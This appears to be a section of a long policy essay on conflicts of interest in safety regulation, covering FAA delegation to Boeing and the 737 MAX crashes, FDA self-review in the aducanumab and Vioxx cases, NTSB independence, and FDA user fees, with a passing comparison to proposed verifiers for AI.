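An airliner needs a type certificate for its design, a production certificate for the factory's ability to build that design repeatedly, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft.

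For a type certificate, the manufacturer and the FAA first agree which rules the design must meet. A new design must meet the current rules, plus special conditions for any features the rules don't cover. They then agree how the manufacturer will show that the design complies with each rule, which may be by calculation, laboratory test, simulator or flight. One rule requires the structure to survive, for three seconds, one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, so engineers bend a wing in a rig. Another requires that everyone on board be able to get out in 90 seconds through half of the exits.

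The company does this work and reports the results. The company's pilots fly the aircraft first. When the FAA is satisfied with the data, it authorises its own pilots to make official test flights, mostly to check what the company has reported. The applicant is responsible for showing that the aircraft complies, and the FAA for "finding" that it does.

The rules are looser for a new version of an old aircraft. The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a change to that design. The manufacturer must assess the parts it changes and the areas those changes affect, but not the rest. In 2019, at the FAA's request, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reviewed the certification of the MAX's flight controls. Its report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that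 the FAA had followed this procedure, but that the procedure was a poor way to assess how many changes together affect the whole aircraft and its pilots. The FAA also let Boeing leave out a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings, because it accepted that installing one would be impractical and too expensive.

### Delegates on the payroll

The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers' staff for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, who worked for the company but dealt directly with FAA specialists. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which authorises a whole unit inside a company and was fully in place by 2009. The company then chose the unit's members, and the FAA had much less say. Members of these units are closer to the applicant than the private verifiers that some people propose for AI, who would work for a different firm.

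Delegation grew partly because aircraft became more complicated while the FAA's staff remained small. Company engineers were meant to handle familiar, low-risk items so that FAA engineers could focus on new or critical ones. Manufacturers also wanted quicker decisions. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on improving certification. An FAA manager and an official from Boeing's ODA unit co-chaired the resulting committee, whose advice led the FAA to expand delegation. By 2018 four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

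The FAA decides which tasks to delegate, can take them back, supervises the unit and issues the type certificate itself. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft.

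The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's unit had around 45 employees, and the unit had about 1,500 members, more than 30 for each FAA employee. The Transportation Department's inspector general had warned in 2015 that the FAA had no sound method for deciding how many staff it needed to oversee ODAs, and that its inspectors' findings often concerned paperwork rather than safety. In February 2017 unions representing FAA engineers complained that the office spent its time meeting Boeing's certification needs. The unions had an interest in protecting jobs, but foreign experts on the 2019 review, who had no such interest, also found too few FAA specialists on the MAX, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported.

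### MCAS

The MAX has bigger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engine casings generate lift that tends to push the nose up further. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Its purpose was to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

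The first version of MCAS was for tight, high-speed turns that airline pilots almost never make. It acted only if the aircraft had a high angle of attack and a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In flight tests the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a stronger version. This could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time, about half of its possible nose-down travel, and no longer needed a high g-force. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on any flight, so one false reading was now enough to set it off in ordinary flight. It could also act again a few seconds after the pilot had corrected it.

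Boeing did not repeat its safety assessment for the stronger version, and the House investigators found no analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. This mattered because the rules require a failure to be rarer the worse its effects would be.

| Rating | Effect of the failure | How rare it must be, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major | More work for the pilots and less margin for error | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
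| Hazardous | Pilots near their limits, a few people badly hurt or killed | Once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion flight hours |

Boeing had rated a false activation in normal flight as major, and that rating did more than any test to allow a design that relied on a single sensor. If an angle-of-attack sensor gave a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 hours, a system relying on it alone would just meet the requirement for a major failure. Had the rating been catastrophic, the same system would have failed 10,000 times too often, and it would also have broken the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. Two sensors that had to agree, and whose faults were independent, would both go wrong in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

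The rating was based on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. Boeing had reason to doubt this, because in November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". That test used the earlier, weaker version. The later version took just over nine seconds to make its full movement, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would have acted only after the movement was complete. The National Transportation Safety Board also found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

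On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a second-hand sensor, fitted the day before, that read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had also pushed the nose down on the previous flight, but a third pilot travelling in the cockpit had told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. That flight's captain did not record this in the maintenance log.

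The FAA responded with an emergency order reminding pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa, and MCAS acted four times. The pilots cut power to the stabiliser, but could not move it by hand at that speed and apparently switched the power back on. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

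### What Boeing's delegates knew

At least four members of Boeing's ODA unit knew about the ten-second test, which appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. None of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to. In 2015 one delegate asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot's inputs, a delegate raised the danger of false readings and repeated activation. Boeing's test pilots dismissed his concerns, and he did not report them to the FAA. When an engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague replied that they did not think so, although the pilot could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position.

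These delegates were good enough engineers to spot both of the faults that caused the first crash more than two years before it happened, but they did not pass the warning on. Working for someone other than the manufacturer does not guarantee that a warning will get through, since Bernice Eddy's warning about Cutter's polio vaccine reportedly stopped with her superior in a government laboratory. But Boeing's delegates had an extra reason to keep quiet, because Boeing paid them and needed the certificate.

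Some delegates went along with the company's preferences from the beginning. In June 2013 a group at Boeing decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training, and a delegate agreed. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or nearly $400 million if Southwest used all its options.

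Boeing surveyed its delegates in November 2016, at the height of the certification work. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House investigators. The results don't show whether the pressure changed any decision. Delegates with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but some may have been more cautious because Boeing ran the survey. Even if the true share were half as large, about 300 of the roughly 1,500 delegates would have felt pressure while acting for the FAA.

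Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But most of what the report says about the delegates comes from Boeing's own emails and documents.

### What the FAA knew

PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) said the international review found that Boeing had withheld key information and that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand MCAS. The review team was more cautious in its covering letter, where it asked whether "inadequate communications" were partly to blame and took no position on whether the FAA should delegate in this way. It did conclude that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it, as AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing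 in Max Certification Report* (2019) explained.

The inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the stronger version of MCAS, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the training officials to let Boeing take MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials agreed, and learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The House investigators could not establish whether the approval and the request were coordinated. Forkner's lawyers later argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign either, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud.

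The FAA learned the crucial fact from its own tests but did not pass it on to the people who needed it. If it had kept all 91 tasks, it would have had more chances to notice the problem, but information could still have been lost between its offices, as the Davis-Besse memo was at the NRC.

Pressure also affected the FAA's own staff. FAA managers overruled their specialists and sided with Boeing over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey from February 2020, 54% of staff in the FAA's aircraft certification service thought the agency did not delegate appropriately, and 56% thought outside influence on it was affecting safety. The managers may have come to see manufacturers as customers, as many of the surveyed staff believed. That is a more likely explanation than the FAA's old duty to promote aviation, which Congress had cut back in 1996, 20 years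 before these decisions.

### The defence of delegation

Two weeks after the Ethiopian crash, Dan Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself. That estimate came from the agency whose arrangements were under attack, and hardly anyone wanted the FAA to take back every task. But Boeing does have far more engineers than the FAA. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post that defends delegation, puts the FAA's certification engineers at about 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more.

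Expertise is also part of the argument for delegation. The people who designed a flight-control system know which of its assumptions are shaky, and an FAA engineer who joins late has to learn this from them. The 737 MAX supports this point, because the sharpest questions about MCAS came from inside Boeing. But it also shows that expertise is of little use to a licensing authority unless the experts are free, and preferably obliged, to share what they know.

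Defenders also point to the safety record. In May 2019 Elwell reminded foreign officials that American airlines had carried seven billion passengers over ten years with one death. This is strong evidence that delegation can coexist with very safe flying. It is weaker evidence for the ODA version, because many of the aircraft flown in those years were certified under the older system of individually appointed engineers. The figure also excludes both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines.

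An authority can also do a few important tests itself. Before the European Union let the MAX return, its aviation authority had its own pilots fly the redesigned aircraft and reviewed the design independently, although it normally relies heavily on the FAA for Boeing aircraft. This work took far fewer than 10,000 people. The hard part is knowing which tests are important. In 2013, the description of MCAS as an addition to an old system made it look unimportant.

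### The 2020 act

The FAA (2021) listed the software's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands first among the faults Boeing had to correct. The new software compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high. The MAX returned to service in the United States at the end of 2020.

That December Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It tackles several of the failures directly:

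- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the pilots.
- The FAA must approve each new member of an airliner manufacturer's ODA unit, and members can speak to it directly.
- Managers who interfere with a member's work for the FAA face penalties.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

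Under these rules Boeing would have had to describe MCAS to the FAA in full, and a delegate worried about it would have had someone to call. The last rule has a weakness, however, because the manufacturer usually makes the first estimate of whether a feature is critical, meaning that its failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight one step below hazardous.

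The act also required an expert panel to examine how ODA holders manage safety. On 5 January 2024, while the panel was still working, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and refitted it without its four bolts, and that nobody had recorded the removal.

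The FAA took back the job of issuing the MAX's airworthiness certificates in 2019, while the aircraft was still grounded, so delegated certificates cannot explain this accident. A government inspector had signed for every MAX delivered since, but an inspector looking at a finished aircraft cannot see bolts behind the cabin wall. As this case shows, having the state issue certificates instead of the company does little if the inspection stays the same.

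The Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Review Panel reported in February 2024, after reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducting seven surveys, according to The Air Current. *Boeing safety 'disconnect' ripped in scathing report* (Koenig, 2024) says the panel found a "disconnect" on safety between Boeing's senior managers and other staff, and that employees who check the company's aircraft doubted they could raise problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit since the crashes, and the panel thought this left fewer opportunities for interference, but managers could still punish a delegate through pay or layoff rankings. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

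### Boeing gets its certificates back

In August 2023, FAA officials tried to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so, and the door plug accident then ended the attempt.

The FAA took more care the next time it delegated work to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. From 29 September, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that eight months of data showed "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. Since 20 July Boeing has issued the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, while the FAA continues to inspect and audit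 the factories.

Alternating the weeks was a sensible test, because both sets of inspectors saw aircraft from the same factories over the same period. Similar findings suggest that Boeing's delegates were not noticeably more lenient than the government. But the findings would also be similar if both sides missed the same faults, which seems likely for anything hidden behind a wall. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing them, so they may have been stricter than usual. The announcement didn't give figures for the faults either side found.

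The decision covers only the final check on each finished aircraft. It does not allow Boeing to approve a new design such as the MAX 7 or MAX 10. MCAS was a design fault, so even a flawless record of issuing airworthiness certificates would not show that a delegate with doubts about the next flight-control system would report them to the FAA.

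## Authorities that review their own decisions

Boeing's delegates had to judge an aircraft that their own employer had designed. Officials at a licensing authority can be in a similar position even if the firm pays them nothing, because they may have to judge their own work. This self-review takes two forms. Officials may help a firm shape its application and then decide whether to approve it, or they may have to decide whether approving a product years ago was a mistake. Congress has investigated the FDA over a case of each form, the first over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab and the second over the painkiller Vioxx.

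### Two trials with different results

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that clears plaques of the protein amyloid beta from the brain. People with Alzheimer's disease have these plaques, but researchers have long argued about whether removing them helps. In 2015 Biogen began two large trials of the same design, Study 301 and Study 302. It stopped both in March 2019, after an independent committee calculated that neither was likely to succeed.

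More data came in after the committee's cut-off date. In Study 302, patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In Study 301, high-dose patients had done slightly worse than those on placebo. Biogen argued that more patients in Study 302 had taken the full high dose for long enough. That may be right, but Biogen proposed this explanation after seeing the results. A useless drug will almost never succeed in both of two trials, but it has about a 5% chance of succeeding in at least one (1 − 0.975²), so a firm that can persuade the regulator to discount a failed trial has a much better chance of getting such a drug approved.

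In May 2019 Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, talked to Biogen's head of research at a conference and suggested a formal meeting. At that meeting, in June, the FDA proposed that its staff and Biogen's analyse the data together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the two sides over the next year. The full number is unknown because the FDA kept no complete record. Biogen wrote up the joint working group's meetings and emailed its notes to the agency.

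The FDA's own statisticians were the main doubters. In September 2019 one of them told colleagues that Biogen had not produced substantial evidence that the drug worked. From about October the working group stopped inviting the statisticians.

Biogen applied for a licence in July 2020, and the FDA called a meeting of outside advisers for November. Normally the firm and the agency each write a briefing document for the advisers. This time they wrote one together, which the FDA had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. FDA staff showed Biogen drafts of the agency's responses, and in October they asked the company to move an FDA-written paragraph into Biogen's section. The statisticians received a draft two or three days before their comments were due.

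The 11 advisers voted on four questions. The first two counts below come from Medthority's *FDA Advisory Committee negative towards aducanumab treatment for mild Alzheimer’s disease* (2020) and the others from Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does Study 302, on its own, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
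| Does a small earlier trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the evidence, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the main proof? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Advisers also accused the FDA of bias in presenting the analyses, according to BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer’s candidate* (2020).

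### A different route to approval

Ordinary approval requires proof that a drug improves how patients feel, function or survive. For serious diseases, the FDA can instead grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate, a measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict such a benefit. For example, it can accept tumour shrinkage as a surrogate for longer survival. The firm must then run another trial to confirm the benefit, but it can sell the drug in the meantime.

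The FDA spent nine months considering aducanumab for ordinary approval. In April 2021 an internal council of experts also reacted unfavourably. Within three weeks Dunn's office recommended accelerated approval instead, using the reduction in plaque as the surrogate endpoint. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug centre, agreed. The head of biostatistics dissented, arguing that the evidence was too weak for any kind of approval. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June.

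Neither the council nor the outside advisers had considered whether clearing plaque was likely to help patients. In November Dunn had told the advisers that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". Their third vote was the most favourable to Biogen, but it concerned the drug's effect on the disease process, and such an effect may or may not slow dementia. Three advisers resigned in protest at the drug's approval.

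The FDA also approved the drug for more people than Biogen's evidence covered. The trials had enrolled only patients with early disease, but the FDA suggested a licence for Alzheimer's disease in general. Some staff at Biogen worried that this would damage the company's credibility, but Biogen accepted the suggestion. A month after approval, following widespread criticism, it asked the FDA to narrow the licence.

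### The FDA's defence

In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, Dunn (2021) explained the decision to the advisers' chair. He pointed out that accelerated approval exists for drugs whose eventual benefit is uncertain, and that the advisers' meeting had focused on direct evidence of benefit. He also stressed how badly patients needed a treatment. The FDA later told the House committees that it had relied partly on newer data from two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, which linked clearing plaque with slower decline.

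Later trials gave some support to the argument that clearing amyloid plaque might help patients. Lecanemab slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 patients in 2022, but gantenerumab, another antibody aimed at amyloid, failed in two trials the same year. The argument was therefore reasonable, but settling the question for aducanumab in three weeks without asking the advisers was much less so.

Eight days before the approval, FDA staff finished a review of the agency's contacts with Biogen and judged them appropriate given the need for a treatment. The reviewers worked in the same drug centre as Dunn, so this too was a kind of self-review. Even so, they concluded that the FDA should not have used a joint briefing document while its own offices disagreed.

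Regulators generally have good reason to advise applicants early. A large trial that measures the wrong thing can waste years and put thousands of patients at risk needlessly. The FDA's reviewers have seen many companies' failed trials, while each company mostly knows its own. The agency therefore encourages firms to meet its staff, and expects more contact when a firm wants accelerated approval, according to the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, 2025).

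Officials give most of this advice before the results are in, so they commit themselves only to a method. Dunn's office worked with Biogen after the results were in and spent a year helping to explain why one trial had failed. To refuse the drug after that, it would have had to reject an argument it had helped to build. The collaboration may not have caused the approval, though. Dunn thought Study 302 might be "a home run", and if he believed this from the start, he might have favoured the drug anyway.

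In this case the FDA licensed drugs and also took on part of the tester's job, by helping to analyse trials it had not run. Its statisticians were independent testers of a sort, but the office in charge of the application decided when they saw the joint document and how much weight to give their objections.

Such problems seem uncommon. HHS OIG examined 24 accelerated approvals and found them in only three, including aducanumab. It had picked ten of the 24 because people it interviewed had raised concerns about them, so the share among all accelerated approvals may be lower. The FDA's files recorded only 13 meetings with Biogen, aducanumab's developer, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals*.

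In December 2022 Congress ordered the FDA to set up a council of senior officials to keep its use of accelerated approval consistent. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when reviewers must consult the council. The FDA carried out a separate recommendation on keeping records of meetings but disagreed with this one, which the inspector general closed as unimplemented in May 2026 (HHS OIG). An office that has worked closely with a firm can therefore still decide whether to consult the council.

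Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year and earned only $3 million from it in 2021. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. By the time Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024, patients had alternatives (AJMC, 2025). Becker's attributes the withdrawal to safety concerns, but Biogen said it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments. It also stopped the confirmatory trial, which therefore will not show whether the drug worked.

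### Vioxx and the office that approved it

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999 for osteoarthritis, acute pain and period pain. It had sped up the review because the drug seemed likely to cause fewer stomach ulcers and other gut problems than older painkillers. In 2000 a trial called VIGOR compared a high dose of Vioxx with the older painkiller naproxen in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Heart attacks were five times as common on Vioxx as on naproxen.

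The trial had no placebo group, because patients without a painkiller would have been in too much pain to stay in it. The fivefold gap in heart attacks could therefore mean that Vioxx caused them or, as Merck argued, that naproxen prevented them. To produce the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, and aspirin had prevented only 44% in a well-known trial of American doctors. So Merck's explanation was unlikely to account for the whole gap, although the true ratio was very uncertain because the trial recorded only about two dozen heart attacks.

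In April 2002 the FDA approved a new label that described the heart risk and advised against long-term use of the high dose. The label did not include the heart risk in its "Warnings" section and did not change how often doctors prescribed the high dose, according to *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*.

David Graham worked in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, which studied drugs' side effects after approval. He and researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider, used patient records to compare Vioxx with its main rival, Celebrex. In August 2004 they found that the risk of heart attack or sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high with high doses of Vioxx as with Celebrex, and 1.5 times as high with low doses. Graham concluded that nobody should take the high dose.

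He told senators that his managers had threatened to stop him presenting the study unless he changed this conclusion. The head of the Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx, suggested in an email that he change it because the FDA was "not contemplating" such a warning. On 22 September, at a meeting of managers from both offices, nobody else thought there was a problem to deal with. Eight days later Merck withdrew Vioxx. Its own trial, designed to see whether the drug prevented colon polyps, had found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking Vioxx than among those on placebo after 18 months of use.

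The FDA gave a different account. Kweder (2004), in *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*, said that scientists in both offices had raised legitimate questions about Graham's methods, and that he had revised his conclusions voluntarily. She credited the FDA with the withdrawal because it had insisted that Merck monitor heart risks in its long trials. The two accounts do not establish whether anyone threatened Graham. But Merck, not the FDA, decided to withdraw the drug, and Kweder did not say that the agency had been planning to do so.

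Graham's more important complaint was that the Office of New Drugs both approved drugs and decided what to do if they later proved harmful, which he called "an inherent conflict of interest". His own office had no power to act and had to persuade the people who had approved a drug that something was wrong with it. He also criticised the FDA for demanding 95% certainty of harm. That standard protects patients before approval by keeping drugs without enough evidence off the market, but it exposes them afterwards because a drug stays on sale until there is enough evidence against it. In his comparisons, Graham wrongly treated the threshold as the probability that a drug is harmful, but he was right about this imbalance.

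The FDA was also slow to act on Vioxx because the signals were hard to interpret and because it could not order Merck to change the label, so it had to negotiate. These problems may explain much of the time between VIGOR and the new label, but they don't explain why the head of the approving office wanted Graham's conclusion to match the agency's plans.

### What changed after Vioxx

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, to study the problem. The institute's report, *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), released in September 2006, recommended putting a member of the safety office on every team that reviews a new drug. It also recommended that the safety office and the Office of New Drugs share authority over safety decisions after approval.

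Graham had told senators about an earlier proposal for an entirely separate safety operation with its own regulatory powers. Kweder called an independent safety office "worth looking carefully at", according to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *‘Independent’ Drug Safety Office Seen As Goal of Senate Vioxx Investigation* (2004). But the Institute of Medicine thought that officials should weigh risks and benefits together. An office that dealt only with side effects might be too quick to withdraw a useful drug, because it would hear about the patients the drug had harmed but rarely about those it had helped. The institute warned that a separate centre might become necessary if its other reforms failed, Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says* reported.

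In September 2007 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which lets the FDA order a firm to change a label, run a safety study after approval or restrict how doctors prescribe a drug, and fine firms that refuse. The act also required the agency to build a system for searching insurance and medical records for signs of harm. HHS noted that the act increased funding for drug safety from both taxpayers and the industry.

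The act gave the FDA much more power over firms but did little to change the balance between the two offices. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, FDA managers planned to give safety staff a clearer role in approvals and label changes. The agency blamed delays on a lack of funding, but the GAO rejected that explanation. The centre that approves drugs still decides what to do when one proves dangerous.

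### The investigators who cannot license

In the United States, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates every civil aviation accident, along with serious accidents on railways, roads and pipelines and at sea. It began work in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also included the FAA, so its investigators had to examine the decisions of another part of their own department.

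In June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew out over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed. The pilots landed safely. Within weeks the NTSB recommended that the FAA require a better lock on the door, and vents to stop the floor collapsing. The head of the FAA instead let the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, make changes to the door voluntarily. In March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

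The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in April 1975. Congress reasoned that the Board would have to criticise other agencies, and could not do so properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" of them. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. These rules do not fully protect the Board's independence, since President Trump removed Alvin Brown, a member, in 2025 before his term ended.

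The Board can take charge of wreckage, demand documents and hold public hearings. It publishes its evidence and what it believes was the probable cause, and recommends changes to regulators, companies or anyone else. It cannot license an aircraft, ground one, write a safety rule or fine an airline, though it does hear appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended. The transportation secretary can reject a recommendation, but must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons.

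The separation is not total, because the Board has only about 400 staff and so invites the manufacturer, the airline and the FAA to help establish the facts. It does not let them take part in the analysis or in deciding the cause. Lawyers cannot use its reports as evidence in suits for damages, which gives firms less reason to dispute the wording.

The Board counts about four in five of its recommendations as adopted by regulators and companies. This figure somewhat overstates its influence, because the Board itself judges whether a response is good enough, the FAA would have made some of the changes anyway, and recommendations that took decades to adopt still count as successes. Around 1970, after a collision in Connecticut, the Board first called for equipment to stop trains automatically, but railways did not finish installing it until the end of 2020. The FAA adopted the Board's 1988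 advice on fires in cargo holds only after the ValuJet crash.

Individual cases are better evidence of the Board's influence. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Within six weeks investigators had used data the FAA already had to count 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there. The Board called for limits on a helicopter route near the airport, and the FAA accepted within days. The FAA, which both ran and regulated the air traffic control system, had not acted on this data itself.

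### Separate testers and separate investigators

If one body tests and another licenses, each case has to pass between them before a decision, which can cause the kind of delay that French senators complained about before the merger there. A separate body that examines the authority's decisions only after something has gone wrong doesn't make licensing take longer, and the authority can keep its laboratory, reviewers and deadlines. The investigators can also manage with a smaller staff, because they examine one failure at a time and can borrow specialists.

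An investigation board could not have done much about aducanumab. Dementia patients are expected to get worse, so a drug that fails to slow the disease causes no obvious event to investigate. Independent statisticians with a right to publish their opinion before the approval decision would have been more useful.

Vioxx is a harder case. Many people have heart attacks without taking any drug, so a doctor looking at one patient could not have told whether Vioxx was responsible. Only a study of thousands of patients could show that, and Graham had done one. But he needed his managers' permission to publish it, and the office that had approved the drug did not have to answer him in writing. A body like the NTSB could have published the study and required an answer, while leaving the FDA to weigh the drug's risk against its benefit.

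## Fees paid by the applicant

Drug companies, which had been helping to fund the FDA through user fees since 1992, provided part of the extra money for drug safety in 2007. These fees create an obvious conflict of interest, but how much they can bias a decision depends on the legal rules for setting and collecting them.

The FDA began charging drug companies fees because its reviews were slow. In 1992 it took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, according to *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants the fees to continue. That year's Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) let the agency charge firms and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA promised to work to deadlines.

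### What a drug company pays

A firm pays the FDA a fee when it applies for approval of a drug, and an annual fee once the drug is on sale. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* gives the rates for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. An application costs $4,600,753 if it needs clinical data and half as much if it doesn't. The annual fee is $416,857 for each strength of the drug, for up to five strengths per approved application.

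In 1993 fees covered 7% of the FDA's cost of reviewing drugs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). By fiscal 2025 they covered 77%, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

Each applicant matters much less to the FDA than that percentage suggests. In 2025 one full application fee was about $4.3 million, or 0.3% of the fees collected for the year. The firm pays on submission and gets nothing back if the FDA turns the drug down. It can recover 75% if the FDA refuses to accept the application for review, or if the firm withdraws it before that decision. A firm that reapplies after being turned down doesn't pay again, so the FDA collects no extra fee by turning a drug down.

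Approving another drug does not raise the FDA's expected fee income, even though annual fees are charged only on approved products and are meant to supply 80% of the total. The law fixes a target for the year's total by formula, and the FDA sets its rates to reach that target, so one more approved drug makes everyone's annual fee slightly smaller. Steven Grossman, the consultant who had doubts about relying on a single trial, told BioSpace that a fee "does not buy yes" but does buy prompt reviews and more reviewers (*Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*).

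He is right about the single fee, but the industry as a whole could still influence the FDA through the agency's dependence on total fees, the deadlines, and the industry's part in writing the agency's goals.

### Dependence on the total

If fees stopped, the FDA would lose more than three-quarters of its money for reviewing drugs. The fees came close to lapsing in 2022, when the president signed the renewal on the day the old law expired. The FDA pleaded with companies to pay their annual fees as soon as possible and drew on its reserves until most of the money arrived in November, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*. Having to ask applicants for money quickly is awkward for a regulator, but there is no sign that the episode changed any drug decision.

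Relying mostly on annual fees makes the FDA's income steadier. In fiscal 2024 the agency collected 25% less in application fees than it had estimated but 6% more in annual fees, so the total was almost exactly on target.

Congress also tried to stop fees from replacing public money. The FDA may collect fees only if public spending on drug reviews stays at or above its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. In 2025 that minimum was $288 million, and the agency spent $399 million of public money. Since the minimum rises with prices and not with the amount of work, fees have paid for most of the growth in review spending.

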